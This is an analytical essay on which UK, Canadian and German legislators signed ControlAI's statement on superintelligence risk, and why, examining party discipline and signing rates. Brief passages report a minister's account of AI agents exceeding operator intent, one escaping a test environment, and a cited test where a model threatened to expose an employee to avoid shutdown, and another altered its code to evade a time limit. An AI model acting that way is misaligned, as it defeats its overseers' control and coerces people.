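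MPs can also show support for a cause by signing an early day motion, which the House almost never debates. By convention, ministers and whips do not sign these motions. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence chatbots* (2026) records 39 signatures on a February motion expressing concern that children may mistake AI chatbots for real people. ControlAI had the support of 44 MPs in May, after more than a year of briefings. Perhaps only a few dozen MPs will readily sign any text about the dangers of AI, although a motion about children is surely easier to sign than a statement about extinction.

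### The 44 MPs

ControlAI publishes the signatories' names but not their parties. The table below groups the 44 MPs by party and compares each party's number of signatories with the seats it won in July 2024. By-elections and defections had changed those seat totals a little by May 2026.

| Party | Signatories | Seats won in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6.1% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2.5% |
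| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1.4% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Reform UK and Democratic Unionists | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Sinn Féin, independents and others | 0 | 16 | 0% |

None of the 25 Labour signatories is known to have been a minister when they signed. The law allows up to 95 ministers to sit in the Commons. If about 90 of Labour's 411 MPs were ministers and holding office made no difference, five or six of the signatories should have been ministers, and the chance of finding none would be well below 1%. Aides are harder to check, because they change often and ControlAI does not publish signature dates. The absence of ministers also does not show that any of them wanted to sign, since ControlAI had little reason to ask people who would have had to refuse.

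Five of the 44 were former ministers. Anneliese Dodds, the most recent to leave office, attended cabinet as development minister until she resigned in February 2025 over cuts to overseas aid. Dawn Butler and Barry Gardiner held junior posts in the Labour governments before 2010, and Sir John Whittingdale and Sir Desmond Swayne served under Conservative prime ministers.

Labour's signatories are far more likely than its other MPs to have been disciplined by their party. In July 2024 and July 2025, under Burnham's predecessor Keir Starmer, the whips suspended eleven MPs who had rebelled over welfare. Four of the eleven (36%) signed ControlAI's statement: John McDonnell, Rachael Maskell, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman. Only 5% of the other 400 Labour MPs signed. Another signatory, Kate Osamor, was suspended for some months in 2024 over a message about Gaza. Rosena Allin-Khan and Bell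 Ribeiro-Addy, who also signed, lost their posts as trade envoys after the 2025 rebellion.

MPs who have already been punished for defying the leadership may feel they have less to lose by signing. But MPs who vote against the government probably also sign a lot of campaign statements, and might have signed this one even if they had never been punished. The list of signatories is not enough to tell which explanation is right. In any case, most of the 25 had never rebelled seriously enough for the whips to suspend them.

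The low signing rate among opposition MPs is harder to explain. Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs risk almost nothing by accusing a Labour government of breaking a promise, yet only four of 193 (about 2%) signed, a third of Labour's rate. One possible reason is that the Conservatives need a large share of their 121 MPs to shadow ministers, and spokespeople are careful about endorsing outside campaigns. All three Conservative signatories were backbenchers. But even if half the party's MPs were spokespeople, the rate among the rest would be only about 5%, compared with about 9% for Labour excluding its ministers and aides, perhaps 135 people.

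The request itself may have put Conservatives off. Many are wary of new regulation, and it would be odd for them to sign a text asking Labour to deliver its own manifesto. The Liberal Democrats had other priorities in technology policy. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a long speech by their science spokesperson, Victoria Collins, about online scams, election security and Britain's dependence on American cloud companies. ControlAI may also have met fewer members of these parties, but it publishes no figures for briefings by party.

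The SNP, Plaid Cymru, the Greens, the SDLP and Alliance won 20 seats and supplied 15 signatures. Their MPs have no realistic prospect of ministerial office at Westminster, so signing does not put a promotion at risk. A group of four MPs can also agree on a position in one conversation. Plaid's Ben Lake signed early, and Liz Saville Roberts, who leads the party's MPs, has also signed. When a leader signs, party loyalty gives other MPs a reason to do the same. The SNP does not seem to have made a collective decision, because four of its nine MPs did not sign.

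Reform UK and the Democratic Unionists, which won ten seats between them in 2024, are also small and far from power, but none of their MPs signed. The small parties whose MPs did sign are all on the left or in the liberal centre, so their attitude to regulating companies probably mattered at least as much as their distance from office.

### What dissent does to a career

Christopher Kam's *Party Discipline and Parliamentary Politics* (2009), which compares MPs in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is the standard study of why MPs who disagree with their leaders usually stay in line. Voters tend to think slightly better of an MP who shows some independence, but Kam argues that leaders limit dissent by offering promotion, threatening punishment, and relying on habits of loyalty that members absorb over years in a party. MPs who dissented damaged their chances of promotion, and those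 whose careers had stalled dissented more.

Benedetto and Hix reached a similar conclusion about Labour rebels in the 2001–2005 parliament in *The Rejected, the Ejected, and the Dejected* (2007). Former ministers were more likely to vote against the government, as were backbenchers whom leaders had passed over. By this reasoning, members who still expect a job have the most to lose by dissenting, and leaders have much less influence over everyone else.

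Length of service gives a rough test of whether hopes of promotion hold MPs back. About 230 Labour MPs first entered Parliament in 2024, and ten of them (4%) signed, compared with 15 (8%) of the 180 or so who had sat before. Ministers cannot sign, and most come from the longer-serving group, so the gap among backbenchers must be wider still. Kam would predict this, because new MPs have the most promotions ahead of them. But new MPs had also had less time to take an interest in AI or get to know the colleagues who were recruiting signatories.

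Kam studied votes, and a signature almost certainly does less damage to an MP's career. A whip considering someone for a junior post has that person's full voting record to hand. An entry on a campaign group's website matters little by comparison, particularly if it repeats the party's manifesto. Labour supporters can also complain politely. The parliamentarian who wrote in LabourList attributed the delay to "competing priorities", which doesn't blame any minister.

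### From a statement to a ban

Alex Sobel's amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, NC12, was more specific than the statement. Any MP can table an amendment, and others can add their names. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* set strict conditions for using the emergency shutdown power. AI would have to have at least contributed to a breach or failure in important networks, and the failure would have to threaten something like widespread loss of essential services or large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse a shutdown.

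The 11 co-sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, Lake, and Iqbal Mohamed, an independent. Three of the seven Labour co-sponsors had lost the whip for rebelling over welfare, compared with four of the 25 Labour MPs who signed the statement. Known rebels may have made up a larger share of supporters as the request became more specific, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

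Three of the co-sponsors were not on the May list: Samantha Niblett from Labour, the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, and Mohamed. Mohamed had also opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025, which Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) reproduces, in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot hold votes. These three were evidently not too timid to sign. Perhaps nobody asked them, they disliked the wording, or they preferred a proposal with some legal content. Some of the 600 or so other MPs who did not sign presumably had similarly ordinary reasons.

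On 16 June the Commons debated NC12 in a group with more than 20 other proposals. It did not become part of the bill, and Sobel later used The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* to encourage the House of Lords to take it forward. Another vote that day shows how little cross-party sympathy counts once the whips are involved. Collins told MPs that her proposal to require a strategy on foreign technology by law had support from across the House, but it lost by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

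Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence followed on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets one opponent reply to the sponsor. The House usually allows such bills to go forward without a vote. Sobel told MPs that a superintelligent system "would amount to a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". According to Pinsent Masons, the bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and restrict work that leads towards such systems. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Like the Canadian statement, the bill includes the danger in its definition of superintelligence, which covers systems able to subvert or get around human authorities.

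The government's refusal to back the bill was public on the day Sobel spoke. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support it but were leaving room for narrower measures on national security. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, was scheduled for Friday 13 November, but that did not guarantee a debate. Bills introduced this way wait behind those of MPs who came high in an annual ballot, and once time runs out in the afternoon, a single MP can stop any that remain by shouting "object". There is no sign that Sobel's bill made progress that day.

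Stan reports that 15 former ministers signed the September letter supporting the ban. The letter asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to assemble "a coalition of the willing". The more than 70 signatories include peers, who have no seats to defend, so the total does not show how many Labour MPs were prepared to ask their own prime minister for a ban.

None of these acts required a Labour MP to vote against the government. Supporting a ban contradicts government policy much more directly than asking for binding regulation, but to a whip both are only statements. This may be why a request for prohibition attracted nearly as many parliamentarians as the mild statement had. If a ban came to a whipped vote, supporting it would be much riskier, and today's lists would be a poor guide to who would still do so.

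Lake's debate on 19 November used the other main opportunity open to backbenchers. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced an earlier debate for the evening of 26 October, but Davies called the November one the first. Either the October debate did not go ahead or it was a short end-of-day debate that nobody counted. The November debate was held in time controlled by a backbench committee, and such a debate cannot compel ministers to act. Eleven days later the prime minister did change his tone, but he credited his officials and the AI companies.

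### The government's shifting message

Labour MPs had contradictory evidence about how ministers would react if they signed. In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told the Commons that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Under this approach, existing regulators deal with AI where people use it, such as in banks or hospitals. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules on AI developers, so a signatory who quoted it drew attention to a change of approach as well as a delay.

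By September, Narayan was in the cabinet as AI minister and sounded more worried. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. One had exploited an unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. He stressed that all the incidents arose in testing or development, and that existing security measures would almost certainly have prevented them. But he also warned that AI could pose a significant risk to national security if it advanced faster than the means of controlling it, which is close to the British statement's claim about superintelligence. He proposed money, guidance and better cyber defences, including £115 million for work on biosecurity and on responding to incidents with AI agents, but no law for the companies developing frontier models.

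Later that month Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later, the government answered a question from Zac Goldsmith in the Lords by again pointing to regulation at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

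At Labour's autumn conference Narayan went further and argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Narayan therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the copyright claim overstated the law. Copying protected material without permission exposes a developer to civil claims from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training.

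On 1 October, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported the minister's views on the mood in Parliament. The headline suggested that he would think less of a colleague who talked about extinction, and for a backbencher who hoped for a job in government, it was probably a better guide than any of the formal statements.

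### Does Burnham's warning make signing easier?

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees, that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

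The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows how far the tone had moved since October. Burnham read out a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, warned that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to control them. He said he did not want to alarm anybody, but that AI able to improve itself without human involvement seemed much closer than it had a few months before. Byrne answered that his committee had recommended many of the same principles two weeks earlier. A Labour backbencher who signs ControlAI's statement looks much less like a crank when the prime minister and a senior Labour committee chair talk like this.

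The decision rule from the previous section gives a sense of the possible effect. When party leaders mildly disliked a backbencher's signature (−2), the backbencher needed a conviction above 0.37 to sign. If leaders became indifferent, almost any positive conviction would be enough, and the example backbencher's score would rise from 0.13 to 0.53. The real change is probably smaller, because Burnham did not adopt what the statement asks for. In his announcement, he did not mention extinction or superintelligence. He asked companies to be transparent, and the only bill he promised to pass was the cyber security one. A Labour MP who signs is still pointing out that the binding regulation in the manifesto has not been introduced.

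Little has changed for ministers and their aides, who would still be endorsing a demand that the government has not accepted. Burnham has not withdrawn the government's objection to Sobel's bill, so MPs who support a ban are still disagreeing with the leadership. His warning could reduce the number of signatures, because a Labour MP worried about AI can now praise the prime minister and feel that doing so is enough.

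The next few months should help show how much party pressure mattered. If fear of the leadership had been holding Labour backbenchers back, Labour's sign-on rate should now rise faster than the Conservatives', provided ControlAI briefs both parties at a similar pace. An increase in Labour signatures alone would prove little, because frightening news about AI could raise signatures in every party.

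## Do members of appointed upper chambers sign more readily?

Members of the House of Lords do not answer to voters, most keep their seats for life, and party leaders cannot remove them for what they say. If fear of party leaders holds MPs back, peers should sign more readily. By May 2026, 44 members of each house had signed, which was a slightly smaller share of the Lords because it has more members. That comparison is crude, because many peers rarely attend and many MPs hold government posts that stop them from signing.

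### How independent peers are

Party leaders nominate most life peers but have little power over them afterwards. Most ministers sit in the Commons, so leaders have few promotions to offer, and many peers arrive near the end of a successful career. They receive allowances instead of a salary, and whips do not decide who gets them. Some peers, the crossbenchers, have no party and take no whip. An independent commission has selected most new crossbenchers since 2000. Another 26 seats belong to Church of England bishops.

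Most peers are party politicians. The Electoral Reform Society's *Party over Principle* (2015) reported that more than 70% of peers took a party whip, and that a quarter of those who entered by political appointment between 1997 and 2015 were former MPs.

They also vote like party politicians. Philip Norton, a political scientist and Conservative peer, described the Lords as a case of "cohesion without discipline". He examined 380 votes between 1999 and 2002, using a measure similar to Carey's, on which a party that always votes together scores 1. The main parties scored about 0.99, much the same as in the Commons. Still, Norton thought the whips' sanctions in the Lords were "twigs rather than sticks", and he concluded that peers vote with their party because they want to.

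Meg Russell, who directs the Constitution Unit at University College London, asked peers in a 2007 survey what worried them about rebelling against their party. Only 4% of those who belonged to a party worried that the whips would act against them. About three-quarters worried about damaging their party group, and nearly half about upsetting its other members. Many admitted that they regularly voted for positions they disagreed with. This loyalty could also discourage a Labour peer, but not a Conservative one, from signing a text that criticises a Labour government.

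The government loses votes in the Lords far more often than in the Commons, but this is weak evidence that individual peers are independent. In Russell's research on 806 whipped votes between 1999 and 2005, the government lost 283, and it would still have lost 275 if every Labour peer who voted had been loyal. No party had a majority, and the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats could usually win by voting together. Only about 18 crossbenchers, a tenth of the group, turned up for a typical vote. *Examining last session's record-breaking number of government defeats* (Anderson, 2022) attributes the record 128 defeats of 2021–22 to Boris Johnson's controversial bills and his government's unwillingness to compromise, not to any change in the peers.

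### The rate among active members

The table uses turnout at one heavily attended vote as a rough count of active peers, because there is no good count of how many attend regularly. In March 2024, 468 peers voted on an amendment to the Rwanda asylum bill and 321 did not, according to *Government Defeat in Lords on Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Bill* (2024). The table also assumes that about 135 MPs and 25 peers were ministers, whips or ministerial aides.

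| Members included | House of Commons | House of Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 44 of 650 (6.8%) | 44 of about 850 (5.2%) |
| Active members | 44 of 650 (6.8%) | 44 of 468 (9.4%) |
| Active members without government posts | 44 of 515 (8.5%) | 44 of about 443 (9.9%) |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because it leaves out people who were not free to sign and most of those whom ControlAI would have struggled to meet. In that row, peers are ahead by a little over one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Even this probably overstates the Lords' signing rate, because some of the 44 signatories may not attend often enough to be counted among the 468.

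Signatures can also be compared with the number of briefings. García Martínez's breakdown of 140 British briefings implies that about 59 were with the offices of MPs, 49 with those of peers and 31 with those of devolved legislators. By May there were 0.75 signatures per briefing for MPs, 0.90 for peers and 1.03 for devolved legislators. These ratios are not success rates, since some people signed without a briefing and the briefing figures stop in February. But if peers were more willing to sign because they have no voters, it would be odd for the elected members in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast to have an even higher ratio.

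### Which peers signed

About 19 of the 44 peers had served in a UK government, counting whips, compared with five of the 44 MPs. These peers include Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, David Howell, who was in Margaret Thatcher's first cabinet, and Jonathan Camrose, who was minister for AI until 2024. Three more had been ministers in Scotland or Northern Ireland. A large part of the list therefore consists of people whose ministerial careers are over. This does not show that former ministers sign at a higher rate than other peers, because the Lords has far more former ministers than the Commons.

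The table below compares the number of signatories in each group with the group's size in March 2024. Labour has gained peers since then, so the true share of Labour peers who signed is lower.

| Group | Signatories | Members in 2024 | Share of members | Voted in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 16 | 278 | 5.8% | 202 |
| Labour | 9 | 172 | 5.2% | 126 |
| Liberal Democrat | 3 | 81 | 3.7% | 67 |
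| Crossbench | 10 | 180 | 5.6% | 53 |
| Bishops | 2 | 26 | 7.7% | 3 |
| Non-affiliated and small parties | 4 | 51 | 7.8% | 17 |

The Labour count includes Michael Cashman, who has sat both with the party and outside it. The two bishops are those of Oxford and Hereford.

Crossbenchers have no whips, yet they signed at almost the same rate as Conservatives. Counting only those who voted in March 2024 would raise the crossbench rate to 19% (ten signatories out of 53), compared with 8% for Conservatives. The true crossbench rate is probably between the overall rate and 19%, since crossbenchers often attend debates without voting. Bishops vote even less. UK Parliament's *Members' Voting Records* (2022) show that the bishops of Coventry, Derby and Ely took part in none of 210 votes, and the Bishop of Durham in 51.

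The most interesting difference is among Conservatives, whose peers signed at more than twice the rate of their MPs. The three Conservative MPs who signed were backbenchers, whereas the peers who signed include Camrose, Earl Howe and Daniel Moylan, who have all spoken for the party from the Lords front bench since it went into opposition. Conservative leaders evidently did not stop their Lords spokespeople from signing. Labour peers had no similar lead over Labour MPs, perhaps because freedom from the whips makes little difference to members who are reluctant to embarrass their own side.

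Eight of the 44 were hereditary peers, who inherited their titles and kept their seats under a 1999 compromise. Full Fact's *Gov Tracker* (2026) puts hereditary peers at about 10% of the House, but they supplied 18% of its signatures. They had unusually little to lose, because the *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* ended their right to sit when the parliamentary session closed on 29 April, and they had known since September 2024 that the government intended to remove them. With only eight people, though, the higher rate may be luck.

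The later careers of the eight hereditary peers who signed are a small test of whether signing brings punishment. The government let the opposition and the crossbenchers fill a number of new life peerages, and hereditary peers were the obvious candidates. According to the House of Lords Library, 29 of the 85 who still had seats in March received one. Four of the eight signatories did (Camrose, Howe, Lord Colville and Lord Ravensdale), compared with 25 of the other 77. Lord Fairfax, Lord Bethell, Lord Inglewood and Lord Strathcarron left the House. Signing does not seem to have hurt anyone's chances, although Camrose and Howe were experienced spokesmen whom their party had good reason to keep.

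### Does a peer's signature matter less?

Peers may risk less by signing partly because ministers do not much mind what they sign. The Commons can overrule the Lords on almost any bill, and the whips cannot use a peer's signature to predict a close vote in the Commons. If so, peers are freer to sign, but that freedom does not help ControlAI much.

Russell (2010) argues that the removal of most hereditary peers in 1999 strengthened the House of Lords, contrary to many predictions. In Russell's work on 283 government defeats in the Lords, the government completely reversed only about four in ten, and the rest had some influence on the final law. Governments often compromise to save time. If ControlAI wants an amendment, signatures from peers could be more useful than the same number from MPs when the government has a large Commons majority.

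Some peers also have credentials that few MPs can match. ControlAI listed Camrose, the crossbencher Beeban Kidron and Browne first among the six featured supporters at the top of its British page. MPs told ControlAI that they worried about their lack of expertise, so support from a former AI minister or Defence Secretary may reassure them. A former Defence Secretary who was retiring from the Lords argued for prohibition in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, and compared the danger with nuclear war. An MP hoping for a first government job would find that harder to write and would get less attention for it.

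### Two debates in January 2026

Peers debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, both times briefly and without a vote. The first debate was on 8 January in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber. Nicholas Fairfax, a Conservative hereditary peer, opened it by thanking ControlAI for help with his speech. He had first raised the subject in the House in his twenties. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. These requests went further than the statement he had signed, which asks only for binding regulation.

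Hansard (2026), the official record, lists 12 speakers besides the minister, and nine of them were on ControlAI's May list. Their arguments differed. Kidron was more worried about the government's dependence on American companies such as Palantir, the data firm. Zac Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms. Camrose, who had signed the statement and closed for the Conservatives, wanted an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence and better international coordination. He never asked for binding regulation, which was the statement's main request.

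Philip Hunt, a Labour energy minister until 2025, opened the second debate on 29 January in the main chamber. He too thanked ControlAI, and he asked his own party's government what it was doing about an international moratorium on superintelligence. He cited the Chemical Weapons Convention and a nuclear de-escalation treaty of the 1980s as evidence that rival states can agree on limits even in bad times.

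The ten speakers in Hansard other than the minister divided almost evenly over an international halt. Hunt, the Bishop of Hereford, Arlene Foster and the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones, all signatories, supported some form of halt. So did another Liberal Democrat, Paul Strasburger, who called a moratorium and binding regulation "our only hope" but was not on the May list. Evidently, members who are willing to go further than the statement do not always sign it.

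The other five had doubts, and none of them had signed:

- Pauline Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but unattainable while Donald Trump was president. She wanted companies to report what they were developing and submit to audits.
- Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbencher and engineer, thought it unenforceable. He preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on whether to compel companies to open their models for safety testing.
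- Narendra Patel, another crossbencher, expected moratoriums to fail and favoured regulation that left room for medical research.
- Wilf Stevenson, from Labour, asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.
- Nick Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda get there first.

Several of these objections are about whether a ban would work, and a member could hold them while taking the danger seriously. Tarassenko and Patel have no party or voters to answer to, so they should feel free to speak their minds, and both used that freedom to disagree with ControlAI. Because a secure seat lets members say what they think, it produces signatures only from those the argument has persuaded.

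The debates probably overstate the House's overall interest, because peers choose which ones to join. But Lords procedure makes it fairly easy for a backbencher to get a short debate. Peers discussed a moratorium in their main chamber almost ten months before Ben Lake's debate in the Commons. Luciana Berger then asked on 3 February when superintelligence might arrive and how it would affect Britain. According to Hansard, the minister told her that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Neither debate changed the government's policy of regulating most AI at the point of use.

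### Canada's appointed Senate

The governor general appoints Canada's 105 senators, who can serve until they are 75, on the prime minister's advice. For most of the Senate's history, prime ministers chose people from their own party. Justin Trudeau expelled senators from the Liberal caucus in 2014. In 2016, as prime minister, he set up an advisory board to recommend candidates on merit. Most senators appointed since then have joined groups without a party whip, such as the Independent Senators Group and the Canadian Senators Group. The Conservatives still have a party caucus.

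As in the Lords, weak discipline has not led the new senators to rebel constantly. Political scientists who have studied Senate votes since 2016 have generally found that the independents divide among themselves more than a party caucus would, but still support government bills most of the time. This may be because they hesitate to obstruct an elected house, or because Trudeau's process favoured people who broadly shared his outlook.

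Four senators had signed by June 2026. ControlAI lists Kim Pate and Tony Loffreda in the Independent Senators Group, Colin Deacon in the Canadian Senators Group and Mary Jane McCallum as a Conservative. All four were appointed through the new process, as were the great majority of their colleagues, so their signatures don't show whether the process affects senators' willingness to sign.

Among Canadian senators, 3.8% signed, compared with 2.3% of MPs, counting only the eight who signed individually. Most of that gap disappears after the same kind of adjustment as for Westminster. This excludes the nearly 80 MPs who are ministers, secretaries of state or parliamentary secretaries, as well as Bloc Québécois MPs, who had no need to sign individually because their party signed collectively. Eight of the remaining 244 or so MPs signed, or 3.3%. If one fewer senator had signed, the Senate's rate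 would have been 2.9%, below the adjusted rate for MPs.

Canada's elected signatories also suggest that a lawmaker's career stage can matter more than the chamber they sit in. All three Liberal MPs on the list, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, are former cabinet ministers. They still answer to voters and a party whip, but like many of the British peers who signed, they have already held high office and may no longer expect to return to it.

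## Does party discipline in proportional systems prevent signatures?

In a list-proportional system, parties win seats in proportion to their votes and fill them from lists of candidates. If voters cannot change the order of the list, members who want another term have to please whoever writes it. Signing an extinction-risk statement could annoy those people, and few voters would reward it. Germany fills more than half of the Bundestag from such lists and had one signatory in April 2026, but ControlAI had barely begun to work there, so this is only weak evidence that lists discourage signing. In Scotland and Wales, where ControlAI has collected many more signatures, list members signed about as often as constituency members.

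### What a personal reputation is worth

Political scientists use the term "personal vote" for the support a candidate wins as an individual. Kselman defines it as support that rests only on the candidate's identity and has no connection with the party. Carey and Shugart (1995), in *Incentives to Cultivate a Personal Vote*, ranked electoral systems by how much a personal reputation helps a politician's career. They scored each system from 0 to 2 on three features, with higher scores where personal reputation matters more:

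- **Ballot:** 0 if party leaders fix the list, 1 if leaders choose the candidates but voters can change the order, and 2 if leaders do not control who stands.
- **Pooling:** 0 if a vote for one candidate helps the whole party, 1 if it helps only some of the party's candidates, and 2 if it helps nobody else.
- **Votes:** 0 if voters choose only a party, 1 if they can vote for several candidates, and 2 if they vote for one.

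The number of seats in each district also matters. When candidates of the same party compete with each other for votes, a larger district gives them more reason to make a name for themselves, because they face more rivals from their own side. On a list that voters cannot change, a larger district has the opposite effect, because few people choose a party for a candidate far down its list.

Closed lists, which voters must accept as they stand, score 0 on all three features. Open lists, such as Finland's, score higher because voters choose among a party's candidates and the most popular ones take its seats. Flexible lists fall in between. The party proposes an order and voters can move a candidate up, but usually only if enough of them choose that person, so the party's order mostly stays the same. A Finnish MP known for warning about AI could win personal votes that help secure a seat, while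 the same reputation would mostly win votes for the party if the MP were on a German closed list.

The ranking, like Carey's later working paper, gives British constituencies, where each party has only one candidate, the same three zeros as Germany's closed lists. They differ only in district size, which matters because voters notice a single name more easily than one of twenty. A British MP therefore has somewhat more to gain from a personal reputation than a German list member, but the ranking gives no reason to expect a gap as wide as 44 signatures to one.

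### How German members take positions

Germans cast two votes, one for a constituency candidate and one for a party's closed list in their state. The list vote determines how many seats each party gets. Under a 2023 reform, a candidate who wins a constituency gets a seat only if the party has won enough list votes to cover it. In February 2025, 23 of the 299 constituency winners did not get a seat, so the current Bundestag began with 276 constituency members and 354 list members.

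Delegates in each state party, not party leaders in Berlin, write the lists, and the law requires them to vote in secret. A member who annoys the leadership but is popular with these delegates may still get a good place, so closed lists do not always give leaders as much power as the theory assumes.

Leaders have more direct influence through the Fraktion, the group that a party's members form in the Bundestag. The constitution frees members from instructions, and a Fraktion cannot take away their seats. But the Fraktion decides its members' committee seats, speaking slots in debates and roles as subject spokespeople. It also controls most of the Bundestag's formal business. A motion needs the backing of a Fraktion or of 5% of members (32 people). Members can send the government a few written questions on their own, but most of what the Bundestag does about AI is done in a party's name.

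In July 2025, for example, nine members of the right-wing AfD and their Fraktion sent the government 30 questions about AI systems that act on their own. *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Aufsicht* (Jünger, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to prevent its shutdown, and an experimental system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that changed its code to get round a time limit. Question 27 asked whether the government was considering a moratorium on AI that could modify itself, until comprehensive legal and ethical rules were in place. The AfD's two parliamentary leaders signed for the whole Fraktion.

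That would be about 150 signatories, or nearly a quarter of the Bundestag, by the method that produces the Canadian total of 33. The comparison would be unfair, because someone can ask about a moratorium without wanting one, and the AfD's questions never mention extinction. But it suggests that a list of individual names is a poor measure of lawmakers' interest when they mostly act through their party.

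German members might also not sign because they could reasonably think that the EU is already dealing with the matter. In its answer, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2025) said that the EU's AI Act already regulates AI models and that it planned no additional national rules. The Act places binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models, which is roughly what signatories of the British statement request, and the European Commission enforces those duties. This would not explain a refusal to sign the Canadian text, because the Act does not prohibit superintelligence.

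Committee votes on AI also follow party lines. In March, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2026) asked the Bundestag to take the social risks of AI applications seriously. Twenty-eight members of Die Linke, a left-wing party, put their names to the motion alongside their parliamentary group. When committees voted on it in June, the Bundestag recorded the result by parliamentary group. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted against it, as did the AfD, while Die Linke and the Greens voted in favour. The motion was about social risks rather than extinction, but a Social Democrat worried about AI could not have supported it without breaking with the coalition.

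A Fraktion's priorities can also change within months. In July 2026, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026) set out the Greens' plans for European AI companies, including at least €100 billion for AI and related technologies in the next EU budget. It mentioned safety mainly as a possible advantage for European industry. In September the Greens called a Bundestag debate on regulating AI (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*, 2026). By late October they were asking for binding safety requirements for powerful, increasingly autonomous systems (Bundestag, *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI*, 2026). Persuading the few people who write a Fraktion's AI policy may achieve more than collecting 20 signatures from its other members.

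Members of the German Bundestag sign controversial texts as individuals when they care enough. In November 2024, 113 of them, from several parties, backed a motion asking the Constitutional Court to consider banning the AfD, although some of their leaders had doubts. That was about 15% of the Bundestag, more than twice the share of British MPs who have signed ControlAI's statement. Party discipline evidently does not prevent members from signing, at least when leaders do not insist on obedience.

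### Constituency and list members in the Bundestag

If lists make members more dependent on their party, list members should behave differently from constituency members in the same parliament. In *Plurality Rule, Proportional Representation, and the German Bundestag*, Stratmann and Baur (2002) found that constituency members sat on committees that let them do something for their area, while list members sat on committees that served the party's supporters, who might live anywhere.

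Gschwend, Shugart and Zittel (2009), in *Assigning Committee Seats in Mixed-Member Systems*, doubted that members' motives depend so closely on how they won their seats. Most successful German candidates stand both in a constituency and on a list. List members who narrowly lost a constituency often keep an office there and plan to stand again, so they have much the same reasons to please local voters as the winner does.

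Ulrich Sieberer's 2010 study of recorded votes in the Bundestag is more relevant to signatures because it measured dissent. He found that constituency members voted against their parliamentary group more often than list members did, though dissent was rare among both. This supports the theory, but party leaders have much more reason to punish a vote against the group than an unwelcome signature.

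ControlAI's one German supporter, Matthias David Mieves, is a Social Democrat who entered the Bundestag in 2021 by winning the constituency of Kaiserslautern. This fits the theory that members who win constituencies would sign first. However, about 44% of members hold constituencies, so a member picked at random would hold one nearly half the time.

It is also unclear how many of his colleagues had a chance to sign. By August 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries. Its separate figures for Britain, Canada and the United States add up to about 380, which leaves perhaps 20 for Germany. This estimate is very rough, because ControlAI rounds its figures down and they come from different dates. If it is about right and German members were as willing to sign as British ones, about ten should have signed. Party discipline could explain the nine missing signatures, but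 so could the fact that signing meant endorsing a policy for Canada.

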